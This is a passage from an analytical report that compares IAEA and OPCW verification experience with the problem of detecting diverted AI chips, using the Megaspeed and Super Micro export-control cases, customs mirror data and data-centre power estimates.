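The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, since a single campaign in 1990 could not account for them, but not how much plutonium had gone undeclared. A gram of plutonium has the same isotope ratios and separation date as a kilogram from the same batch, so inspectors can infer little from a trace on a glovebox wall about how much passed through.

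Albright reports that inspectors considered two scenarios. North Korea might have processed more fuel from the research reactor than it had declared, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams of extra plutonium. Or it might have removed additional rods from its larger reactor at Yongbyon and separated several kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb.

The amount of waste could have helped to show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix estimated that separating one kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 90 grams would leave about 18 cubic metres, and 9 kg would leave about 1,800. A small amount of plutonium is easy to hide, but 1,800 cubic metres of waste needs a proper storage site. The IAEA therefore had good reason to ask for access to waste stores, although the discrepancy alone could not show that the suspected sites contained waste.

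Without access, outsiders could only estimate how much plutonium North Korea had. American intelligence agencies judged that it had enough for one or possibly two weapons, reportedly 8 to 9 kg, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Albright estimated that it could have 6 to 13 kg, but warned that such estimates might be too high because no analyst wanted to be caught underestimating.

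The IAEA had another chance to settle the question in 1994, when North Korea began unloading the larger reactor. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions and test whether they had been there since the reactor started in 1986, as North Korea claimed. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods only after moving them to a storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the reactor each had come from. It then unloaded the fuel so quickly that by 2 June the IAEA considered the opportunity lost. In 2002 the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* stated that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

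North Korea handed over thousands of pages of operating records in 2008. American officials said they had found no evidence in an initial review that North Korea secretly extracted plutonium from the Yongbyon reactor complex before 1992, and Albright thought the records would be extremely hard to forge. Lewis still saw reasons for suspicion, including the number of anomalies and a 70-day shutdown of the reactor in 1989, but no proof that North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb before 2002. The records do not show that the original declaration was correct, because North Korea could have run several small reprocessing campaigns and failed to declare some of them.

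The IAEA had strong evidence that North Korea's declaration was false but almost no idea how large the discrepancy was. Chip accounts would tend to have the opposite weakness. If customs records list 12,000 more chips than a state declares, the verifier knows the size of the discrepancy from the start, but not whether the declaration is false, because the chips may be in a warehouse or abroad.

### Why special inspections stayed rare

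Acton and his co-authors count only one other case in which the IAEA publicly invoked special inspections, in Romania in 1992, where the new government itself asked for one. Olli Heinonen writes in the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that the IAEA went there to check unreported plutonium experiments from the Ceausescu era. Romania made the request in May, and the director general reported the results in September.

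The number of special inspections depends on whether those at declared sites count. In January 1992 the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* reported about half a dozen over the previous 20 years. Those were probably at declared sites, because Blix said in 1993 that the IAEA had never before used a special inspection for an undeclared one. North Korea was still the most recent case in November 2010, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more ‘special inspections’* (2010).

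Acton and colleagues believe the North Korean crisis made the IAEA hesitant to request another special inspection, even where it had good grounds. The former officials in the PNNL interviews say that even before the crisis nobody wanted to use one, because it implied that the state was under suspicion. Heinonen points to the Board's decision in the early 1990s that special inspections should happen "in rare occasions only", which some people took to mean almost never.

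Another, more reassuring explanation is that some states cooperated. South Korea and Libya had both failed to report nuclear activities, but they gave inspectors all the access they asked for, so the IAEA did not need to invoke its special powers. Hesitation seems the better explanation for Syria. Inspectors found uranium particles of a type not in Syria's declared inventory at the site of a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. Syria refused access to three other sites, but by November 2010 the IAEA had still not demanded a special inspection.

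In 2010 the IAEA's head of inspections, Herman Nackaerts, said that the agency wanted to lower the threshold for special inspections and use them more often. This would make inspections easier to request, but a state could still refuse. Acton and his co-authors therefore suggest making the consequences of refusal more credible. If a state refused, the Board would find it in non-compliance, but could delay referring it to the Security Council or refer it for information only. If the state then cooperated fully, the Council could promise not to impose sanctions, even if inspectors discovered a reactor.

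A finding of non-compliance does not guarantee access either. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, citing years of inadequate cooperation over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in June 2026 but still could not reach Iran's enrichment plants. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that in October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was still urging Iran at a Security Council meeting to grant immediate access, which he called "Iran's legal obligation".

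## Chemical trade: import and export declarations that rarely match

Chemical trade resembles the sale of AI chips more closely than plutonium does, because private companies carry out most of it, in large volumes and across many borders. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and controls the chemicals that go into them. Exporting and importing states each declare their trade in these chemicals every year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, compares the two figures and finds that they disagree for most transfers large enough to test.

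### What counts as a discrepancy

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) describes Schedule 1 chemicals as having little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals have major ones. Factories use phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, to make plastics. The OPCW considers monitoring trade in scheduled chemicals essential to preventing the return of chemical weapons.

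For Schedules 2 and 3, each state adds up its imports and exports of every chemical over a calendar year, listed by trading partner. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) calls a difference between the two states' totals a transfer discrepancy if it exceeds a fixed quantity:

- 1 kg for BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2
- 100 kg for the other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2
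- 1 tonne for the remaining Schedule 2 chemicals, which are mainly ingredients for weapons
- 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals

If one state declares exports of 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and its partner declares imports of 20 tonnes, the 35-tonne difference is a discrepancy. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) notes that a discrepancy also arises when a state declares a quantity above the threshold and its partner declares nothing.

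These limits don't depend on the size of the trade. Declarations of 60 and 31 tonnes pass even though one is only about half the other, while declarations of 10,000 and 9,960 tonnes fail over a 0.4% difference. In 2023 states traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in at most 1,613 transfers, an average of at least 353 tonnes each, so a 9% difference on an average transfer would exceed the limit. The IAEA bases its alarm threshold on how much measurements usually vary when no one is cheating, but the OPCW's limits don't account for such variation.

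### Seven in ten fail to match

The figures for trade in 2019 come from the Stimson Center, and those for the next four years come from the OPCW's annual reports (OPCW 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025).

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With discrepancies | Share of those above the threshold | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2020 | 1,574 | 823 | 613 | 74% | 94 |
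| 2021 | 1,625 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

Over the five years, 72% of transfers above the threshold had discrepancies. The share among all transfers was 37%, which is misleadingly low because it includes transfers too small to produce a discrepancy. The Stimson Center found similar rates in earlier years.

The discrepancies in 2023 involved 89 states, nearly half of the Convention's 193 parties. Each one is between two states, so these 89 states had an average of about 13 discrepancies each.

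States report the most dangerous chemicals much more consistently. Both states must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before a Schedule 1 transfer, and both must also include it in their annual declarations. States reported 81 such transfers for 2020 to 2023, and for 71 of them (88%) both states filed both reports. This is an easier test, since it covers only whether both states reported the transfer, and there were never more than 29 transfers a year. The result still suggests that advance notice of each shipment would give a chip agreement better records than annual totals would.

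### How honest records come to differ

According to the OPCW's guidance, drafting errors are among the most frequent causes of mismatches. An official might enter kilograms as tonnes, or litres as kilograms. In some countries "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes and in others it means one thousand five hundred, so misreading the comma can create a discrepancy of 1,498.5 tonnes.

Officials also confuse chemicals. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter that declared 55 tonnes discovers that 20 of them were a different Schedule 3 chemical. It corrects its figure to 35 tonnes, while the importer's figure is 20. The OPCW no longer counts the remaining 15-tonne difference because it is below the limit, although nobody has explained it.

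Declarations of mixtures can differ even when both states follow the rules. States need not declare mixtures containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or of most Schedule 2 chemicals, but they may set a lower limit. If the exporter's limit is 10% and the importer's is 30%, a mixture containing 20% of the chemical appears only in the exporter's declaration. In an OPCW example of this, the two states declare 25.8 and 21 tonnes for the same trade, and neither has to correct its figure.

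Some mixtures also have their own identification number. An exporter might declare 58 tonnes of such a mixture, while the importer declares its two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The quantities add up, but the comparison produces three discrepancies, one for each identification number. Servers could cause the same problem for AI chips if an exporter recorded one server and the importer recorded the eight chips inside it.

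One shipment can produce two discrepancies. If it leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter declares it in one year and the importer in the next, so the declarations match in neither year. The same can happen when a shipment passes through a third country and the exporter declares that country as the destination. Chemicals may also pass through a free port, a zone with relaxed customs controls, without the knowledge of the government responsible for the port.

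Trade can also go unreported for more ordinary reasons. Some states collect reports only from companies whose own trade exceeds the threshold, although the treaty requires them to add up every company's trade. Several small dealers can then together export more than a tonne without appearing in the national total. Some states also submit their declarations late. In 2024, the OPCW received 76 of 102 annual declarations on time.

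The parties to the Convention had no agreed definition of "import" and "export" for its first 11 years. The World Trade Organization records that they adopted a common definition for these declarations in 2008, partly to reduce discrepancies. There were still discrepancies in later figures.

### What the OPCW does about them

The OPCW writes to the states concerned and asks them to explain each discrepancy. A state replies on a spreadsheet by choosing a cause from a list and entering the quantity affected. If it admits an error, the OPCW treats the new figure as an amendment to the state's declaration. If the cause is a year-end shipment, the OPCW deducts the quantity from the discrepancies in both years.

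Under the guidance, a state does not have to attach invoices or customs papers. It can also choose "not identified", which means it has checked its figures and found no error. If both states do this, the discrepancy remains. A successful correction shows that the two governments now agree on how much of the chemical crossed the border, but not what the buyer did with it.

The OPCW also tries to prevent discrepancies. It has worked with the World Customs Organization, which maintains the product codes used by customs offices worldwide, to help officials recognise the most traded chemicals. In 2022 the two bodies trained customs staff, and the OPCW discussed with member states a prototype for recording chemical transfers on a distributed ledger, a database that is copied to each participant.

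The annual reports do not give the number of discrepancies that states later resolved or a breakdown by cause. For each year from 2021 to 2024, the OPCW wrote only that it continued to follow up. The reports omit the share of discrepancies that remain unexplained after a serious attempt to resolve them, which is the most important figure for an escalation rule.

### Mirror data and the route through Singapore

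Economists find similar gaps in mirror data for ordinary goods. Part of the difference arises because exporting countries usually record what goods are worth when they leave, while importing countries add the cost of insurance and freight. The International Monetary Fund long assumed that these costs added 10%, and later lowered the figure to 6%.

Trading hubs also widen the gap between import and export records. Robert Feenstra and Gordon Hanson (2004), in *Intermediaries in Entrepôt Trade*, found that Chinese goods re-exported through Hong Kong left at prices averaging 24% higher than when they entered. The two records can also name different trading partners. China might record a sale to Hong Kong, while the final buyer's customs office records an import from China. The share of a gap that these causes explain depends on the goods and the route, so no single percentage can be subtracted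 from every pair of records.

Servers sold through Singapore, Malaysia or Hong Kong would raise all of these problems. Suppose an American company ships 1,000 servers to a reseller in Singapore at $300,000 each, or $300 million in total. The reseller adds 10% and sends them to Malaysia, and freight and insurance add another $3 million. Malaysia then records imports of $333 million and, if it lists goods by where they were made, attributes them to the United States. American records show no exports to Malaysia, so the two countries' accounts differ by the full $333 million even though every server arrived.

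If the verifier knows the route and compares the two totals, the gap falls to $33 million. If the reseller diverts 100 of the servers, containing 800 AI chips, to a forbidden buyer, Malaysia receives 900 servers worth $333,000 each, or $299.7 million, which almost exactly matches the American figure. The diversion therefore hides the discrepancy that honest trade would have produced. Anyone using Malaysian or Indonesian customs records to trace Nvidia chips therefore needs quantities and model names, and ideally serial numbers, as well as prices.

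Gaps in mirror data can still reveal wrongdoing when they are larger where traders have more to gain from misreporting. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei, 2004) compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gap was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax on a product. It was smaller when similar products were also heavily taxed, which suggests that importers were evading tax partly by mislabelling goods as lower-taxed ones. Random clerical errors would not follow tax rates. The pattern is good evidence of smuggling or misreporting, but it does not identify the importers responsible.

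### No challenge inspection since 1997

A challenge inspection under the Convention would take place at short notice. The suspected state would have no right to refuse, whereas North Korea could keep the IAEA out by withholding consent. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of member states, could stop the inspection.

The treaty sets no minimum quantity or standard of proof for a request. The requesting state must supply the information behind its concern, and the Council can reject a request it considers frivolous or abusive. A trade discrepancy could therefore form part of a request, but the OPCW staff who compare the declarations cannot make one, so a government would have to accuse another government.

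No trade discrepancy has ever led to a challenge inspection. The OPCW's director-general confirmed in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no party had requested one since the Convention took effect in 1997. All 4,891 inspections of chemical plants that the OPCW had carried out by August 2025 were routine, so nobody knows what a challenge inspection prompted by a trade discrepancy would find.

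States have instead asked for missions designed for specific cases of the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals, including in Iraq, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom. At least some host states wanted the visit. Ukraine, for example, asked the OPCW in 2024 to examine a grenade and soil from a trench. A request from the host state avoids the accusation that a challenge inspection implies, much as Romania's invitation made a special inspection easy for the IAEA.

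Syria was far less cooperative, yet the OPCW pursued discrepancies there for a decade without a challenge inspection. The discrepancies concerned Syria's declaration of its weapons programme, not its trade. The OPCW held repeated consultations, interviewed people, visited sites and took samples. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a weapons production plant, four research and development sites and activities involving six undeclared warfare agents. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues and considered only seven resolved. The discrepancies did conceal violations, but the OPCW found them by examining each discrepancy and gathering physical evidence.

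### Too common to matter, or never sorted

Trade discrepancies may be too common to be useful as a warning. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 transfers conceal a violation, the same base rate as in the earlier example of monitored sites, and the comparison flags all 5 along with 70% of the compliant transfers. It would flag about 697 compliant transfers, and only 0.7% of flags would be correct, barely more than the base rate of 0.5%.

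Routine inspections offer some support for this view. From 2021 to 2024 the OPCW inspected 636 industrial sites and recorded no "uncertainties", its formal term for doubts that a state must clarify. In 374 of these inspections (59%), it recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Incomplete declarations were therefore common at sites where inspectors found no serious problem. However, the OPCW selects many of these sites at random, so the results do not show what causes the trade discrepancies.

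The high rate could also mean that the OPCW has never properly separated suspicious discrepancies from clerical ones. This explanation fits the evidence better. Many of the known causes leave traces that a verifier could check, such as a shipping date or a mixture's concentration. But the published totals combine missing declarations with small percentage differences, and do not show whether the importer or the exporter failed to report a chemical. This distinction would matter a great deal for chips, because a buyer hiding them would declare fewer than the supplier had shipped.

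Sorting could make the same records much more useful. If checks cleared 95% of the compliant transfers in the example and none of the violations, 35 compliant transfers would remain alongside the 5 violations, and about one flag in eight would be correct. To get this result, inspectors would need to demand documents, because a violator can also blame a typing error. If that excuse cleared half of the violators, only about one remaining flag in fifteen would be correct.

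## Megaspeed and Super Micro: missing chips in Southeast Asia

American investigators have pursued two cases in which AI chips seemed to be missing. The first involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Customs records list about 50,000 more Nvidia chips delivered to Megaspeed than Nvidia accounted for. In the second, a buyer in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer, but had no obvious place to run them all. US officials visited both buyers. They have obtained one guilty plea in the Super Micro case but had announced no charges over Megaspeed by mid-November 2026.

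### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. It bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that such rentals are generally legal under American rules, as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence is smuggling, so the investigators needed to know where the chips were, not just who was using them.

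Newspapers raised doubts about Megaspeed in October 2025. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used import records from the trade data company ImportGenius to show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office found two employees.

Bloomberg published a larger total that December, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by another data company, Big Trade Data. According to a summary by Crypto News Navigator, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each, between 2023 and November 2025. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies trade records, also gives $4.6 billion but takes the figure from press reports, so it does not independently confirm it.

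Megaspeed's own records point to a much higher figure. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes documents reviewed by Reuters that cover $13.3 billion in deals for Nvidia hardware. At the average customs price, that would buy about 390,000 chips. The number delivered may be lower, because some orders may have fallen through and the total may count the same servers twice if Megaspeed bought and then resold them.

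A verifier could learn which of the $13.3 billion in deals had produced chips if it could match each order to arrivals. One deal was an order for $804 million worth of GB300 chips from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Malaysian customs records show GB300s worth about $787 million reaching Megaspeed in November 2025. The two values differ by only 2%, so they may describe the same purchase. Until the other orders are matched in the same way, the estimated number of missing chips will depend heavily on which records are used. Nvidia accounted for about 86,000 chips, 50,000 fewer than the customs total but about 300,000 fewer than the deals might imply.

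### Two meanings of the missing 50,000

Reports disagree about what the 86,000 figure represents. Grunewald writes that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. On this account, the missing chips make up 37% of the expected stock and are the equivalent of "material unaccounted for" (MUF) in nuclear safeguards.

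*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a different comparison, between two sets of records. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through its hardware partners, the companies that build Nvidia chips into servers, and this count was 50,000 short. The shortfall would mean that Nvidia did not know about, or did not report, more than a third of the chips Megaspeed had received. It does not necessarily mean that anyone looked for chips and failed to find them.

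That is quite possible, because Nvidia does not sell most of these servers itself. The New York Times found that most of the chips in its records came from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions for supplying technology to China's military.

Both accounts come from Bloomberg, which published one article in December 2025 and another in November 2026. Summaries of the first article clearly describe a shortfall on site. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* says Nvidia saw tens of thousands fewer chips in the data centres than had been imported, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, describes the gap similarly. Neither gives the figure of 50,000.

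Crypto News Navigator reports that more than half of Megaspeed's imports came from Nvidia's Blackwell line, the generation after the H100, but that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centres.

- If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, Megaspeed imported over 68,000 Blackwells and fewer than 68,000 older chips. Even if Nvidia saw every older chip, it would have seen only a little over 70,000 in total, so 86,000 is too high to be the data-centre count.
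- If "more than half" refers to money, $2.3 billion at the November price of about $45,000 each would buy some 51,000 Blackwells. That leaves about 85,000 older chips, and a total of 86,000 seen on site would fit well.

The published figures are inconclusive. Most likely, there were two gaps, one in the data centres and one in the sales count given to officials, and later accounts conflated them. There is good evidence that tens of thousands of chips were missing from the data centres, but the exact figure of 50,000 may come from the sales count.

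If the sales count is short, an inspector would next ask server makers and distributors for their invoices. If chips are missing from data centres, the inspector would ask where else the owner keeps them.

The size of the shortfall also depends on when Nvidia's teams made their count. The import total runs to the end of November 2025 and includes at least 17,544 GB300s that arrived that month. If the teams counted before those chips arrived, they should have expected about 118,000 chips rather than 136,000, and a count of 86,000 would have been about 32,000 short. Nuclear plants avoid this problem by closing their books on the day they measure their stock.

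### From a records request to unopened boxes

In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) wrote that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring of possible chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. They did not describe the activity. The American investigation did not start because of the public discrepancy. When it began, Megaspeed had been buying chips for about a year, and most of its Blackwells had yet to arrive.

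In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The indirect sales mattered because many of the chips came through other companies. In June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed its chief executive. This was an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the declared buyer has the exported goods and is using them for the declared purpose.

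The visit came only about a month after the request for records, whereas in North Korea seven months passed between the first inconsistencies and the formal demand for access. The two departments have not published what the agents found, but they said the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, so the visit evidently did not clear the company.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that the company had sent its own teams to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence that Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Some of the equipment was still in boxes, awaiting installation, and Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let the team look inside some of them. When Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, learned of this, he halted shipments.

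The refusal to open the boxes left the discrepancy unresolved, because the supplier could not check the contents from the outside. A company that buys chips faster than it can install them will normally have some in boxes, and a customer may have honest reasons to keep expensive equipment sealed. Teter seems to have acted on the refusal rather than on the size of any shortfall, much as the IAEA's Board based its finding against North Korea on denied access.

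Nvidia has not described the halt consistently. The company now says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, a date the joint statement supports. Yet Stanciuc reports that in mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told it did not. In 2026 Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity. At the Senate hearing, Huang did not know when Nvidia had informed the Commerce Department of its decision.

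The halt also failed to stop deliveries. The 17,544 GB300s arrived in Malaysia five months after Nvidia says it imposed the ban. Nvidia says the Commerce Department let it keep sending parts and replacement components, but these could hardly account for so many chips. A fleet of 136,000 chips would need about 600 replacements a year at the 0.45% annual failure rate recorded at an American supercomputing centre. A more likely explanation is that another company sold Megaspeed chips it had already bought from Nvidia. A supplier can refuse orders placed with it within a day, but its ban has little effect on chips already held by resellers unless the resellers are also told to stop. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner as late as November 2026.

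### "Substantially" all

Nvidia's public statements about the missing chips have become more confident, although it has published no new figures. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. After Bloomberg asked about the discrepancy the following month, Nvidia said it had inspected additional warehouses that held the missing hardware. An Nvidia official said none of the hardware had gone to China but would not say whether the amount in storage matched the shortfall. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and in November 2026 Huang said it had "counted every one".

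The warehouse explanation is plausible because data centres take longer to build than servers take to ship, and a company that expected shortages would buy early. But buying early was expensive. At the average customs price, 50,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion, and most of the Blackwells had been in the country for more than six months when Bloomberg published its article. A verifier could test the explanation by asking when each data centre was due to open and whether it had since received the chips.

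"Substantially" is too vague to close a case. If it meant 95%, 6,800 of the 136,000 chips could still be missing. They would be worth about $230 million and be enough for a sizeable computing centre. Even at 99%, 1,360 could be missing. Huang's later claim implies that no chips are missing, but without a list of models, locations and serial numbers, nobody outside Nvidia can compare it with the customs records.

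However, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told US officials it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. There could be an innocent reason. Megaspeed might have moved its servers out or signed the leases under another name, and the US government has listed seven related companies in three countries whose names it could have used. The contradiction is specific enough that somebody could resolve it by checking the two leases and the visitor logs, without entering either building. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant.

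At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in data centres and at a data-centre project in Shanghai. A serial number recorded there would be much stronger evidence than a gap in the totals, because it would show that a particular chip had gone somewhere forbidden. It would not show how many others had gone with it, just as the glovebox traces in North Korea did not show how much plutonium was undeclared.

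Huang told the senators in written testimony, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," and said Nvidia would keep investigating. Megaspeed has denied smuggling chips. It says it complies with all American and local laws governing shipments of advanced technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

### Who could open the boxes

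Nobody involved had both a reason and a clear right to search the data centres. Megaspeed let Nvidia in because it wanted to keep buying from Nvidia. Nvidia's only possible response to a refusal was to stop selling to Megaspeed, and once it had stopped, Megaspeed had less reason to let Nvidia's teams back in.

The Commerce Department could demand records from Nvidia, an American company. Its agents have no police powers in Singapore, so they needed the Singaporean authorities to go with them. Those authorities could question Megaspeed's managers and might be able to seize its papers, but most of the chips were supposed to be in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Singapore's police have no authority. The joint statement does not mention a visit to any site in either country.

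Malaysia was much better placed to enter the data centres on its own territory. Lim (2025), in *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*, wrote in March 2025 that the Malaysian government, under pressure from Washington, had begun to track chips passing through the country. Such tracking could show whether a server that entered Malaysia had left again, which import records alone cannot show. It also gives an exporting country a reason to want the host government's help from the start, since the evidence for a search, the company's managers and the building may be in three different countries.

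An international agreement could fix this by giving one body inspection rights in every member state. The agreement would still have to deal with chips in countries that had not joined.

### A penalty without a finding

The US Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), which also noted that no charges had been reported against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026. On 23 November, almost a year after the Megaspeed discrepancy became public, the US government took its strongest step when Commerce filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

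Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's reason for the listing, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The rule includes no claim that any diversion took place. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments made the decision. Selling the seven companies items covered by American export rules now requires a licence, which officials will normally refuse.

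This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and lower even than the one needed to find that Megaspeed had broken a rule. It resembles the IAEA's standard for seeking a special inspection, which is that the available information is "not adequate". But the IAEA's standard leads to a request for access, whereas the American one led to a penalty. The government did not have to find the chips, and Megaspeed could not block the decision by refusing to open its boxes.

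A group of supplier countries could adopt a similar step for an AI agreement and suspend deliveries to a party that would not explain a large discrepancy. This would stop the gap from growing during the inquiry, but it would not affect chips already delivered and would have little effect on a country that made its own. A suspension would also badly hurt an honest company if the discrepancy turned out to be a clerical error, so there would need to be a quick way to lift it, such as a successful count.

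A day after the blacklisting, Liang (2026) reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the American and Singaporean investigations were both continuing. No investigator has published a count that reconciles the customs total with Nvidia's figures, although the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed more than two years ago and outsiders have been able to compare the two for about a year.

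### Super Micro: from dollars to megawatts

The second case concerns a customer that had more servers than it appeared to need. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company, which repackaged them and sent them to customers in China.

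Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that large quantities went to China. They specifically describe at least $510 million worth as diverted, all of it between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often say that the group diverted the full $2.5 billion, which goes further than the charges.

The indictment does not name the buyer, but Grunewald, relying on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok firm. He writes that servers worth $2.5 billion would need over 100 MW of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred MW.

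Anyone can repeat this check with public prices. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that a Chinese company sold 308 servers, mostly Super Micro models, for $92 million, or about $300,000 each. These were probably H100 or H200 servers. PC Gamer reports that a unit with the newer B200, the size of a large suitcase, sold for $489,000 on China's black market, around 50% above the normal price of about $326,000. Both kinds of server usually hold eight chips, and at full load they draw about 10 kW with H100s and 14 kW with B200s.

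| Step | If every server held H100s | If every server held B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a server | $300,000 | $326,000 |
| Servers for $2.5 billion | 8,333 | 7,669 |
| AI chips, at eight per server | 66,700 | 61,400 |
| Power at full load | 83 MW | 107 MW |
| Power with 30% added for cooling and other equipment | 108 MW | 140 MW |

Both columns are consistent with the figure of over 100 MW. If Thailand had 300 MW of data-centre capacity in total, one little-known company would have needed between a third and a half of it. Other tenants were presumably already using most of that capacity.

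None of the inputs is exact. The $300,000 may include a premium for scarce goods in China, in which case the buyer got more servers for its money and needed even more power. The 30% overhead is an assumption and could be higher in a hot climate. The earlier rule of thumb of 1 kW per H100 would give only 67 MW, because chips in ordinary use seldom all run at full load. But the conclusion doesn't depend on exact inputs. If the H100 estimate were double the true figure, the buyer would still have needed 54 MW, the load of several large buildings.

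This check can therefore reveal mismatches that clerical errors cannot explain, such as a small office where the purchased chips would need a 100 MW data centre. By contrast, a discrepancy of 50,000 between chip totals may be due to a missing invoice. The check also needs only the value of the purchases and a rough idea of the country's data centres, so a verifier can make it before any site has declared anything.

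A mismatch can still mislead, because the buyer might have planned to use the servers in another country or bought them before a data center was finished. Fast-growing companies that rent out AI chips do this routinely, and many of them were unknown a few years ago. Grunewald observes that in most alleged smuggling cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for, but he is describing companies that had already come under suspicion. Nobody has published how many honest customers would fail the same test. The joint statement counts seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, which shows that diversion happens repeatedly but not what share of large orders it affects.

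Timing might separate the two groups. The $510 million of servers shipped from late April to mid-May 2025 would number about 1,700 and need roughly 22 MW. To use them, the buyer would have needed a large new data hall that was either ready or could open within weeks. A verifier who compared each month's deliveries with the capacity due to open soon afterwards could have asked about these shipments that spring, rather than waiting until the two-year total looked implausible.

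At 1 kW each, Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would need at least 136 MW. Tom's Hardware describes a gap between Megaspeed's declared data-centre capacity and the hardware it imported. This gap would support the idea that many chips were not running at its sites, whether they were in storage or in China.

### The supplier asks about floor space

Super Micro's own staff seem to have had a similar suspicion. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the manufacturer's compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits as the buyer's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases showing that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers.

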